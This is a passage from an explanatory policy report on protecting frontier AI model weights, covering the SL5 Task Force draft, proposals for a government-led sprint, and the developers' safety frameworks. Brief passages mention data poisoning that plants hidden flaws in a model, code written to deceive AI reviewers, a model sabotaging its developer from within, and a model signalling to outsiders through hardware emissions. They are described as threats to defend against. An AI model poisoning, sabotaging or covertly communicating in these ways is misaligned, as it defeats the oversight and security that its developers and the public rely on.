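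Researchers could not write code interactively inside an enclave, because all code must be tested and cryptographically signed before it runs there. This would particularly burden interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model and requires direct access to the weights. SL5 would therefore slow some of the safety research it is meant to allow time for. Experiments that don't need the weights could run under looser rules elsewhere on the isolated network.

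Training a model across several sites would also become difficult. Enclaves are not allowed to connect directly to one another, so data transfers that exceed the cap have to travel on encrypted drives. The paper says this may make distributed training infeasible and asks for evidence on whether encrypted long-distance links could be made safe enough instead.

Some difficulties begin below SL5. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, monitoring tools that work on office networks may not be able to handle the volume of data in AI systems. Stopping a cluster to contain an intrusion also wastes expensive computing time, so a company has to decide how strongly it must suspect an intrusion before stopping the cluster.

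### Protecting weights while chips use them

A chip has to decrypt the weights to use them. Under the draft, AI chips in an enclave would decrypt data only inside the chip, prevent the surrounding server from reading their memory, encrypt traffic between chips, and resist physical tampering. These measures defend against an attacker who controls the server's software and against a spy or corrupt technician who can touch the hardware.

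The chips now on sale don't do all of this. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory isolation depends partly on the server's main processor, and commercial suppliers don't promise to stop physical attacks. Thiergart and colleagues also describe composition attacks, in which someone combines permitted operations in a way that leaks data. A chip could guard against this by checking the order of operations, as a 2024 research design called Ascend-CC does. Developers could instead restrict the chip to larger blocks of code that they have checked in advance, which needs no help from the manufacturer but complicates their engineering.

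Security features have to be in a chip's design before it goes to the factory. A developer that asks for them after the chip is on sale must wait for a later generation, so it needs to negotiate with manufacturers years before it needs the protection. Requiring these features also gives researchers fewer chips to choose from and slows changes to the code that runs on them.

### Shielded buildings

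For buildings, the draft borrows US intelligence rules for rooms that hold highly classified information. Walls, floor and ceiling must form an unbroken enclosure, without windows unless safety codes require them. People must enter one at a time through interlocking doors. The draft forbids wireless devices, cameras, microphones and video calls inside. Racks that process protected models need shielding that reduces radio emissions by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power.

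These measures defend against state teams that can get inside a building, or near enough to read the signals its equipment gives off, and would be excessive against a criminal gang. The shielding also addresses the stranger possibility that a model might communicate with someone outside by varying its hardware's emissions.

Everyone who uses the SL5 network would have to work in such a space. The draft allows secure offices in cities such as San Francisco, connected to the data centers by encrypted links. That avoids moving the engineers to a remote site, which Thiergart considered extremely hard because none of them want to live in the desert, but it adds more buildings to protect. A company's own chief security officer or site manager would certify these buildings, and the draft describes the assurance this gives, compared with government accreditation, as uncertain.

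### Vetting the staff

The draft sorts jobs into five sensitivity levels. Applicants at every level complete a private version of the US government's security clearance questionnaire, and the top two levels add interviews with the applicants and their references. The company repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 at the highest. Only people at the highest level may enter secure areas without an escort, and they must do so in pairs.

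Critical operations on the weights need two people's approval. If Dean's upper estimate is right and 1 percent of staff work for a foreign state, two approvers chosen at random would both be working for that state in one case in 10,000. The real protection is weaker, because a state willing to spend years on the theft could recruit several people and try to get them assigned to the same task.

These rules are meant to counter threats from insiders, including those whom a state recruits or coerces. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is enough against a state, since a company can't search government records as an official investigator can. They also list unresolved problems with screening foreign employees and with monitoring staff under California and Illinois law.

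Government practice may not suit AI companies either. Thiergart said that US clearances take too long, that many technical staff aren't US citizens, and that strict compartmentalization would reduce productivity too much. Excluding every foreign researcher would leave a spy agency fewer people to approach, but it might reduce a company's lead more than espionage would.

### Checking suppliers and data

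A state that can alter a chip during manufacturing can install a backdoor that bypasses every later defense. The draft calls for a list of all suppliers, several sources for critical parts where possible, and physical inspection, such as by X-ray. Companies would also test a sample of AI chips before accepting a delivery. Sampling is much more likely to catch a flaw present in every chip than sabotage of a few. If one chip in 1,000 were altered and a company tested 500, it would have about a 39 percent chance of picking at least one altered chip, and it would still have to recognize the alteration.

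Making everything domestically would take too long. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warned that moving the supply chains to the United States "will take years" and that most AI chip fabrication and packaging happens in Taiwan. Thiergart agreed that there was no time to move them and proposed compensating with other safeguards.

The draft also treats training data and outside code as supplies. An attacker can plant material that gives a model a hidden flaw, so the draft requires developers to hold everything from outside in a separate area until it passes screening. Researchers could no longer install a new software package or load a new dataset immediately. The screening may not work against a state, because reliably detecting such material is an unsolved research problem, so a company can't meet this requirement simply by spending more.

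### The Task Force and the national sprint

The SL5 Task Force began in March 2025. Lisa Thiergart leads it with Philip Reiner, chief executive of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Its technical group had about 100 members when it wrote the draft, and a separate group of executives advises on strategy. The team has since been building mock SL5 data centers, according to *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a page from MATS, a research training program.

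The Task Force wants companies to operate SL5 themselves, with government help for what they can't do alone. The largest gap is vetting, for which the draft suggests classified contracts, shared information or new legal authority. Government cooperation could also give companies access to NSA-certified encryption equipment and to trusted chip factories that normally supply government contractors.

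*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Sella Nevo, lead author of RAND's 2024 report, proposes a more government-led approach, in which the White House's National Security Council and Office of Science and Technology Policy would coordinate a national program of two to three years. The table lists the program's main tasks.

| Government body | Task |
|---|---|
| NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA | Develop ways to audit AI companies' software and share them |
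| DARPA, the military research agency | Develop tools that rewrite insecure software or prove mathematically that it works as specified |
| National Science Foundation and DARPA | Fund chips and clusters that resist tampering and signal leaks |
| Commerce Department | Trace AI parts and software from manufacture to use |
| CISA and the agency that handles security clearances | Design faster screening for AI staff |
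| Defense or Energy Department | Build pilot facilities, then full-scale SL5 data centers |
| NSA, Cyber Command and CIA | Attack important AI systems every quarter to test them |

The full-scale data centers would cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and operate them through partnerships with companies, much as the Energy Department does with its national laboratories. The smaller pilots would come first and run finished models, but not do pretraining. In an emergency, they could protect a model whose strategic importance became clear only after training.

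RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) suggests that building secure facilities for finished models is no longer the main obstacle to SL5. It describes SL5 facilities that developers or governments could build today with proven technologies, including data diodes, which let information flow in only one direction. This is more optimistic than RAND's 2024 view, but the scope is narrower. The software is fixed, connections are limited and few people may enter, so these sites suit national security and emergency work better than general use. They also protect a model only once it arrives, so a thief could still take the weights earlier from the cluster that trained it.

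### Switching SL5 on when needed

The Task Force and Nevo both want the United States to have SL5 available before anyone has to use it. The draft's goal is that a company could activate SL5 within six months of deciding to, while the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* gives three to six months. Nevo argues that developing the tools doesn't itself slow AI progress, because a company can wait to deploy them. A company that doubts the forecasts could therefore prepare for SL5 without accepting its daily restrictions yet.

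How well this works depends on how much a company can leave until the last six months. Software is the best candidate for delay because AI agents could help audit code, replace insecure components and write proofs of correctness. They will probably get faster at all three as they approach the point where SL5 is needed. But attackers can write code designed to deceive an AI reviewer, so people would still need to check the most important results.

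AI can do much less to speed up construction and procurement. It might shorten the design of a chip or building, but manufacturing and construction would still take time. Permits for power plants and transmission lines alone can take years, according to *Special Compute Zones*, from the think tank Institute for Progress. Vetting is also slow because investigators have to find and interview people. Construction, procurement and vetting must be finished before the six months begin.

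The switch can't undo earlier thefts, and if a state already has a compromised chip in the cluster or an agent among the senior staff, the company may bring either into the new system. A company would therefore need clean hardware and careful vetting well before it restricted everyone's work, which makes the option more expensive than it first appears.

Shielding a data center could also be expensive if it delays opening, whether or not the company ever disconnects the site. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimated that a one-year delay would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt US data center more than $500 million over its lifetime. At the same rate, a one-gigawatt site would lose more than $5 billion. A developer with a site ready to open is unlikely to wait a year for shielding, but it has a better chance of avoiding such a delay if it plans the shielding into its next site.

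### A simple calendar

OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher is March 2028. Thiergart and colleagues also quote a January 2026 essay in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that AI capable of autonomously building its successor was perhaps one to two years away. That gives a range from January 2027 to January 2028, and the table uses the later date.

The calculation assumes that the draft's 2028 to 2029 date is when companies could first choose SL5, that a company chooses it immediately, and that activation takes six months.

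| SL5 becomes available | SL5 is running | Delay after Amodei's later date | Delay after OpenAI's target |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2028 | July 2028 | 6 months | 4 months |
| January 2029 | July 2029 | 18 months | 16 months |
| December 2029 | June 2030 | 29 months | 27 months |

SL5 arrives after OpenAI's target in every row. If a company could do all the activation work in advance and start SL5 on the day it became available, only the January 2028 case would come before the target, by two months. If OpenAI's target slipped by a year, SL5 would be eight months early in the first case and still four months late in the second. Nevo's sprint would also miss the current target. If it started in January 2027, it would end between January 2029 and January 2030.

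These dates are uncertain. OpenAI's is a goal, Amodei's wording was tentative, and the first system called an automated researcher might not justify SL5. A state could also decide to steal a model before it reached that point. Still, the Task Force reached a similar conclusion without this arithmetic. According to the Institute for Security and Technology page, on the default path SL5 will probably not arrive before automated research does.

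A company that wanted SL5 running by March 2028 would have to decide by September 2027 and have its buildings, chips and vetted staff ready by then. Otherwise, it would have to slow its research or temporarily accept weaker protection, such as SL4.

### Proposals for federal help

The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan called for technical standards for high-security AI data centers. According to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), the first result was a July 2026 NIST draft. That draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), examines threats and gaps and proposes basic measures. It is a starting point for ordinary data centers, far from a plan for SL5. A NIST (2026) workshop agenda from the same month also included talks on the SL5 draft and on a RAND standard for SL3.

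*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, drew on input from 21 experts and recommended developing a standard in phases, starting from a baseline of current good practice. That would give companies measures to adopt now, but work on the slowest parts of SL5 has to start before the last phase.

Other proposals go beyond standards. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) called for a permanent way for federal agencies and industries to coordinate on threats and emergencies. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, November 2026) argued that Washington should treat the security of frontier developers as a national security responsibility instead of leaving it to private business decisions. This would address companies' weak incentive to pay for SL5. Thiergart had suggested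 the gentler approach of offering cheaper power or exemptions from building rules to companies that reach a given level.

The federal government's current role is much lighter. In a June 2026 executive order, it asked developers to voluntarily submit their most powerful models for review up to 30 days before release (Buntz, 2026, *Trump’s AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder*). This is also late for security, since a company may have been using the model in its own research for months by then.

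How much government should spend depends partly on how likely automated research is. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues favored policies that cost little or bring clear benefits even if automated research never arrives. Nevo's software audits and supply chain maps would qualify, because they would also help against ordinary spies and criminals. Full-scale data centers, at tens of billions of dollars, are harder to justify on those grounds. Pilots would cost less and show whether the designs work, but each year spent on them would delay the larger facilities further past the developers' dates.

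Greater federal involvement also gives the government more control over the technology. In *Locked Down*, Leicht considers the national security risks real and a government lockdown inevitable, but warns that blindly trusting the process could place frontier AI in the hands of intelligence agencies or "capricious political appointees". Leicht wants security measures that also distribute some power. The Task Force's plan does this better than Nevo's because companies would keep their own facilities. Government ownership would make it easier to pay for SL5 and require it of everyone, but it would also put the most capable models in government buildings.

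## Security promises in developers' safety policies

Each company currently decides how much security its models need. Five leading developers have written some of these decisions into policies that name the dangerous abilities a model might acquire and the protections the developer intends to have in place by then. The policies are voluntary, although some laws now require developers to publish such documents.

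The most recent text in the table is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8. The table also covers the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, and the 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* and xAI's *Risk Management Framework*. Companies revise these documents often (Anthropic changed its own four times between April and July 2026), so the promises in rows dated 2025 may since have changed.

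| Developer | Version | Capability trigger | Security | Attacker named | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3.4, July 2026 | Significant help with known types of chemical or biological weapon | ASL-3 protections or better | Most attackers | Company commitment |
| Anthropic | 3.4, July 2026 | Replacing the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of these types | Roughly SL4 | Well-resourced, well-staffed groups | Recommendation; the company itself promises ASL-3 or better |
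| Anthropic | 3.4, July 2026 | Automating or dramatically accelerating research | Roughly SL4, plus strict controls on insiders | Top-tier states; insiders with maximal access | Recommendation, with conditional commitments |
| OpenAI | 2, April 2025 | "High" capability | "High" security standard | None | Company commitment with a competitor clause |
| OpenAI | 2, April 2025 | "Critical" capability | "Critical" standard, to be defined later | None | Company commitment with a competitor clause |
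| Google DeepMind | 2025 | Substantially accelerating AI progress | Roughly SL3 | None beyond the RAND level | Recommendation |
| Google DeepMind | 2025 | Fully automating AI research | Roughly SL4 | None beyond the RAND level | Recommendation |
| Meta | February 2025 | Uniquely enabling a catastrophic cyber, chemical or biological attack | Access for a few experts; protection against theft where feasible and commercially practicable | None | Company commitment within those limits |
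| xAI | August 2025 | None tied to security | Enough to prevent theft of critical model information | Motivated non-state actors | Statement of company practice |

Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind use RAND's levels, and both use them in recommendations.

### Anthropic's promises before 2026

Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023 and built it on if-then commitments. If a model passed a certain capability level, the company had to introduce stricter safeguards, including better protection for the weights. Anthropic (2026) later explained that it had defined the early sets of safeguards, ASL-2 and ASL-3, in detail, but had deliberately left ASL-4 and beyond mostly undefined until it knew more about the models that would need them.

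Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly promised not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm without safety and security measures that kept the risk acceptable. If a model could dramatically accelerate AI development, Anthropic would need ASL-4 security, which "would protect against model-weight theft by state-level adversaries".

Read literally, that went beyond SL4, because it made no exception for a state's top-priority operations. But Anthropic had not specified the controls that would achieve it, so outsiders couldn't check whether the company was on schedule.

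Anthropic later narrowed its standards. In October 2024, it dropped protection against distillation from ASL-2, reasoning that models at that level weren't yet dangerous enough to need it. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, it expanded the group of insiders the standard didn't have to stop from "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones.

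Anthropic gives two reasons in the changelog, which it also summarizes on its policy page. First, the biological danger that ASL-3 addresses involves many people using an unguarded model, and a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around the safeguards) is more likely than theft to lead to that. Second, Anthropic thought too few employees could steal a model to affect the risk much.

That argument is reasonable for misuse by large numbers of people, but it leaves a security gap, because an outsider who takes over an employee's account gains much of the employee's access. The change also means ASL-3 doesn't match SL3, the first RAND level designed to stop insiders. A critic suggested that Anthropic made the change because it couldn't meet the old standard in time. The timing fits that explanation but doesn't prove it.

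### Why Anthropic rewrote the policy

Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, replaced this structure. One column now lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do, and another lists what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic describes the industry-wide measures as its "north star" but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic gave several reasons. Capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, so the company often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one. In February, for example, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its lower threshold for automated research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like. Federal action on AI safety had also been slow. Finally, one company might not be able to implement some of the stricter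 safeguards alone.

The main argument was that if one developer pauses to improve its protections while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one loses influence over how AI develops. Anthropic said this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic's argument from technical difficulty is weaker for the level its new policy recommends, which is roughly SL4. To show how difficult the higher levels were, Anthropic quoted RAND's 2024 judgment that SL5 was "currently not possible", but RAND did not say the same of SL4. Technical difficulty could explain a refusal to promise SL5, but a refusal to promise SL4 rests much more on cost and on the fear that competitors won't pay it.

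### What Anthropic recommends to the industry

For automated research, Anthropic recommends that a developer be able to make a strong argument that stealing its weights would not make anyone, including a team backed by a top-tier state, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It says this "would likely mean security roughly in line with RAND SL4". SL4 isn't designed to stop a state's top-priority operations, so the two statements are hard to reconcile.

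Anthropic says the requirement depends on the strongest plausible attackers who are not bound by a credible safety regime, which leaves some room for a higher level. An international agreement could therefore reduce the security each developer needs, if the participants trust it enough to stop guarding their weights against one another.

The recommendations on insiders are much stricter than ASL-3. Under them, even a malicious employee with maximal access, up to the chief executive, should not gain a significant ability to cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic expects this to require compartmentalization, monitoring or other strong internal controls.

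A model reaches the automated-research threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. The threshold is also reached if overall AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the change. For example, if the effective computing power behind AI normally grew ninefold in a year, doubling the speed would produce two years of growth in one, an 81-fold increase.

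Version 3.4 also says that the threshold isn't crossed if AI speeds up research but other factors slow it down, and overall progress stays constant. This makes sense for a threshold meant to detect runaway improvement, but it is odd for security, because a model that kept progress going while everything else slowed would be extremely valuable to a thief.

### What still binds Anthropic

Anthropic's remaining security duties are fairly specific:

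- It must keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for models that give significant help with chemical or biological weapons. It may change the particular controls.
- It must maintain a Frontier Safety Roadmap with goals for security and other areas, publish a redacted version, and report whether it meets the goals.
- It must publish a Risk Report every three to six months that describes its security measures and how well they work. The report must also discuss whether a model has crossed a threshold and, where relevant, whether Anthropic meets the recommendation for it.
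- It must keep its practices in line with what a Risk Report describes, or track and report noteworthy changes.
- It must delay development in two situations that depend on competitors.

The commitment to keep ASL-3 is the only one on this list that sets a minimum level of security today. The roadmap and reports only require a company to plan and disclose, so it could satisfy them while openly saying that its security falls short of SL4.

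The duty to delay could require more, but its conditions are hard to meet. It applies if Anthropic has built, or is about to build, a model that crosses the automated-research threshold, and if it has clear evidence that no competitor will do so soon. Anthropic must then wait until it can make a strong argument, along the lines of its industry recommendations, that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that, according to Amodei, the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. A lead large enough to trigger this duty may therefore never exist.

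Anthropic must also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor at this level can argue convincingly that its own risks are contained. The delay lasts until Anthropic's overall protection matches or exceeds theirs. This duty does not apply if even one competitor is secretive or careless. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

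Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. If they justify going ahead largely by comparing Anthropic's risks with those of other developers, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve. The commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objected that Anthropic promises to make a good argument and then decides for itself what counts as one. It concluded that the policy contained almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models, though it found the Risk Reports, roadmap and internal veto points useful.

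Anthropic must get an outside review only once a Risk Report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits too much for readers to judge the risk. At least one independent reviewer must then see the report with almost nothing removed. This requirement could be valuable because security details are among the parts most likely to be left out of a public version. But by then Anthropic would already have the model that a state would most want to steal.

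### Goals with dates

Anthropic says in its roadmap, updated in October 2026, that its models could plausibly automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. Its broadest security goal has a later deadline of July 1, 2027, by which it aims to complete a "strong majority" of a list of improvements that would harden its systems against attempts to compromise weights and training. A separate goal, due on January 1, is to keep central records of all critical AI development and have AI search them for signs of theft or sabotage.

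Anthropic has also revised a goal in its roadmap. *Previous goals*, its archive of completed and revised targets, includes a small simulation of research under extreme security, with isolated networks and matching physical protection. In May 2026, Anthropic postponed the first phase from May to September to put more effort into the general improvements. By then, it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, when powerful AI might arrive.

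In October, Anthropic reported that it had broadly achieved the substance of this goal and had tested work in prototype environments, but had not focused on physical security. This is useful preparation for SL5 but not a commitment to operate at that level. Anthropic calls its roadmap targets public goals rather than hard commitments.

Anthropic can also do more than its policy requires. In November 2026, it raised the safety and security standards it wanted to meet before training its next model and, according to Mathur, moved the start of pretraining from November to January. Better protection for the weights was one of the reasons. Amodei said he might extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

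This is good evidence that Anthropic is willing to give up some time for security, but weaker evidence of what it will do when the stakes are higher. Version 3.4 sets no fixed security standard for starting a training run, so the same executives could choose differently next time without breaking the policy.

### OpenAI's High and Critical standards

OpenAI has promised since 2023 to match its security to the danger of its models. In its first Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it would tailor security to models with "high" or "critical" risk in order to prevent exfiltration. It also ruled out further development of any model whose risk remained "critical" after safeguards.

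The 2025 version of OpenAI's risk framework sorts capabilities into two levels. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a model with High capability needs safeguards before deployment, and one with Critical capability also needs them during development. An internal group advises OpenAI's management on whether the safeguards are sufficient, and management decides.

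OpenAI's High security standard covers areas such as layered defenses, access management, supply chain security and audits. It calls for the company to share the main audit findings internally and summarize them publicly. But OpenAI doesn't say which attackers the standard should stop, and the wording is too general for an outsider to tell whether the company meets it. One 2025 reading put the standard at about SL2 or slightly better. That estimate is based on a list of themes, so OpenAI's actual security could be considerably stronger.

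OpenAI put off defining its security standard for Critical capabilities. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, noted that the company had not yet specified any responses to Critical capabilities. The delay was easier to defend while such models seemed distant, but in *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, OpenAI designated Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity.

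Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that much of the document dated back to 2023. OpenAI had also paused internal work on Astra until it met stricter controls, described in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* as a "new security bar". OpenAI set out the safeguards for Astra separately from the framework.

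On November 18, OpenAI published safeguards for research, internal use and public release, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). They include training models without an internet connection and stopping a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. These measures are mainly meant to contain the model. Training offline would also make remote theft harder, but it isn't a standard for how capable a thief OpenAI must be able to stop.

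In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit new laws, but said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind links research automation to RAND's security levels more clearly than other developers do. Its 2025 framework recommends roughly SL3 for a model that substantially accelerates AI progress and roughly SL4 for one that can do AI research essentially without human involvement. It recommends only SL2 for some other dangerous capabilities.

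A RAND level is much more informative than a list of security themes. However, Google DeepMind published little about how it would reach these levels and gave outsiders no way to check whether it had. It also repeatedly described its planned measures as recommendations.

Meta's 2025 framework covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons but has no threshold for automated research. For the most dangerous models, Meta promised to stop development, restrict access to a few experts and protect the weights as far as was feasible and commercially practicable. Under the commercial condition, Meta could forgo strong security as too expensive without breaking its promise.

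xAI named an attacker, which OpenAI and Meta did not. Its 2025 text describes security sufficient to prevent a motivated non-state actor from stealing critical information about its models. That is closest to SL3, though it doesn't mention insiders and sets no higher level for more capable models. Nothing in it addresses theft by a state.

### If competitors do less

Three of the companies said in their 2025 policies that their safeguards could depend on what others do. OpenAI said that if another developer released a High or Critical system without comparable protection, "we could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". OpenAI would first have to confirm the facts rigorously and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

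Google DeepMind set no such conditions. Its adoption of the framework "may depend on whether" organizations "across the field adopt similar protocols". Anthropic said in its 2025 policy that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent measures. It would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

The companies gave similar reasons. OpenAI said that a competitor's dangerous release could raise the overall risk and limit how much OpenAI's safeguards could reduce it. Google DeepMind argued that its measures would protect society only if all relevant organizations did the same. Anthropic expected to add little to the risk in such a case.

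This reasoning works best when the models are equally capable. Guarding a model that helps make a pathogen achieves little if anyone can already download a similar one. The reasoning works badly for the leading developer. If it loosens its security because the second-place company has done so, a thief could steal a more capable model than any competitor has.

OpenAI's clause is also hard to use as written, because a company rarely knows how well its competitors protect their weights. Rigorous confirmation would usually require a competitor's cooperation or a public security failure. But this requirement also makes it harder for OpenAI to use the clause as a hasty excuse.

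Version 3 of Anthropic's policy no longer needs a clause of this kind because it makes no unconditional commitment to SL4 that the company might have to lower. This is more candid about the possible effects of competition, but it also means Anthropic no longer has to announce that it is lowering its safeguards. The Risk Reports partly make up for this, since they must discuss any gap between Anthropic's security and its recommendations.

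### Whether the policies stop at SL4

In 2025, a critic argued that the companies' policies promised only SL3 to SL4 for powerful AI, that this was very inadequate, and that the companies probably wouldn't keep even those promises. The critic noted one exception, Anthropic's plan to defend against state-level theft, but doubted that it was credible.

The later texts mostly support the first part of this criticism. Anthropic has replaced the exception with a recommendation of roughly SL4. Google DeepMind's 2025 recommendations go no higher than SL4, xAI's policy describes a non-state attacker, and neither OpenAI nor Meta named a RAND level. None of the five texts commits its developer to SL5, and "SL3 to SL4" overstates their binding promises.

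The same critic wanted companies to say what security would be appropriate if they didn't have to compete, and expected the answer to be SL5 by the time AI made a company's staff ten times as fast. Anthropic's industry column comes close to providing this, but it lists SL4. Anthropic's published view of what would be adequate is therefore lower than that of people who want SL5, so they disagree about more than who should bear the cost.

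The capability thresholds that trigger each security level matter as much as the levels themselves. OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement requires either a superhuman AI research scientist or several months in which each generation of models takes a fifth as long to develop as it did in 2024. Anthropic's threshold can be met when the pace of progress doubles. If making staff ten times as fast triples the pace of progress, and the same power law holds throughout, staff would have to work about 4.3 times as fast to double the pace and about 29 times as fast to increase it fivefold.

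By that rough conversion, Anthropic's trigger comes at about the fivefold productivity gain at which Greenblatt wanted SL5. OpenAI's trigger comes far later, although its High standard would already apply at a fivefold gain. A developer could follow either policy exactly and still have less protection than Greenblatt asked for when its models first provided that gain.

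## The protections developers say they have in place

Anthropic has described its security in more detail than the other four developers. Most of that detail comes from its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, published on May 22, 2025, alongside Claude Opus 4. Claude Opus 4 was the first model to which Anthropic applied its two ASL-3 standards. The deployment standard covers misuse of a model through Anthropic's own products, and the ASL-3 Security Standard covers attempts to steal the weights.

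### Why Anthropic called it a precaution

At the time, Anthropic had not decided whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3, the standard for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. Anthropic had judged an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to be safely below that threshold. Opus 4 did clearly better on some weapons-related tests, including tasks about acquiring a virus, and some outside testers said its performance was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tried. Anthropic could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had passed the threshold.

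Anthropic said it acted before it was sure Opus 4 had reached the threshold because it wanted the protections ready before they became necessary and expected to need practice running them. If further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold, Anthropic could return it to the weaker ASL-2 standard. *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, stayed under ASL-2.

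The decision was less voluntary than the word "precaution" suggests. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required the company to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. The company then needed ASL-3 security or an equally strong temporary substitute, such as keeping the weights on a single-purpose isolated network. If it could do neither, it had promised to delete the weights.

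The release of Opus 4 also drew a complaint that Anthropic had not defined ASL-4, the next level up. Anthropic had promised in 2023 to do so by the time it reached ASL-3, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic later added that its current policy did name the capabilities that would require ASL-4, but the policy still lacked the detailed warning signs promised in 2023. This gap mattered for weight security because Anthropic planned to defend against theft by states at ASL-4.

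### Which thieves ASL-3 covers

Under ASL-3, Anthropic aimed to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". These attackers were politically motivated hackers, criminal groups, terrorist organizations, corporate espionage teams and some of its own employees. Anthropic included state-sponsored groups only when they use broad techniques against many targets at once.

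Anthropic's ASL-3 standard does not cover state programs that specifically target the company, whether they invent a new method of attack or recruit an employee. It also excludes about ten non-state groups that have the resources or backing of a state and can build new attacks from zero-days. In RAND's terms, ASL-3 covers OC1, OC2 and most of the outsiders in OC3, but not the targeted state operations that make up OC4 and OC5.

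Anthropic expected its tests to confirm that the model would not make the excluded attackers much more dangerous. This is reasonable for weapons, because a state with its own weapons scientists gains little from a model that helps novices. But Anthropic also required ASL-3 security for any model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. A state that stole such a model would gain the equivalent of many junior AI researchers.

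### The insider clause before and after

Anthropic changed its promise about insiders on May 14, eight days before it announced ASL-3. The earlier wording was in version 2.1 of its policy, which had been in force for only six weeks.

| Version | Promised protection | Insiders outside the standard |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1, March 31, 2025 | Robust controls against most insider risk | Highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state |
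| 2.2, May 14, 2025 | Robust controls against basic insider risk | All sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state |

In the new version, "sophisticated" refers to an insider's access, not skill. A basic insider has no access, even temporary, to systems that process model weights. A sophisticated insider has standing access or can request temporary access. A finance employee without such access therefore counts as basic, however skilled at theft, unless a state is behind the theft.

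In the text, Anthropic doesn't explain what "systems that process model weights" are or how many employees can use them. One critic guessed that the phrase covers anyone who can work with the weights without going through a tightly restricted interface, which could be a large share of the technical staff. Anthropic called the amendment "a minor revision" on its policy page.

On automated research, Anthropic argued that if a model could replace a junior researcher, the main danger would be the model sabotaging the company from within, which doesn't require anyone to steal it. The critic replied that whoever stole such a model could use it to speed up their own research. ASL-3 also had to suffice for every model up to the next research threshold, and a model could be extremely valuable to a rival long before reaching it. Anthropic put normal progress at about a 35-fold increase in effective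 computing power a year, and a model would cross the threshold only by raising that to about 1,000-fold.

The critic also pointed out that employees can judge their company's security by asking how easily they could steal the weights. If the standard doesn't require protection against employees, the fact that they could easily steal the weights no longer shows that the company has broken its promise.

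Given the timing, Anthropic may have briefly broken its own policy. If it concluded before May 14 that Opus 4 needed ASL-3, and its controls met only the weaker wording, it fell short for at least a few days. The critic acknowledged more innocent explanations, such as Anthropic having met the old standard with temporary measures that were too costly to keep. Anthropic's ASL-3 report doesn't settle the question, because it doesn't give the date of the decision or compare the controls with the old wording. The critic thought the immediate danger was small and that other companies had much weaker protections for similar models.

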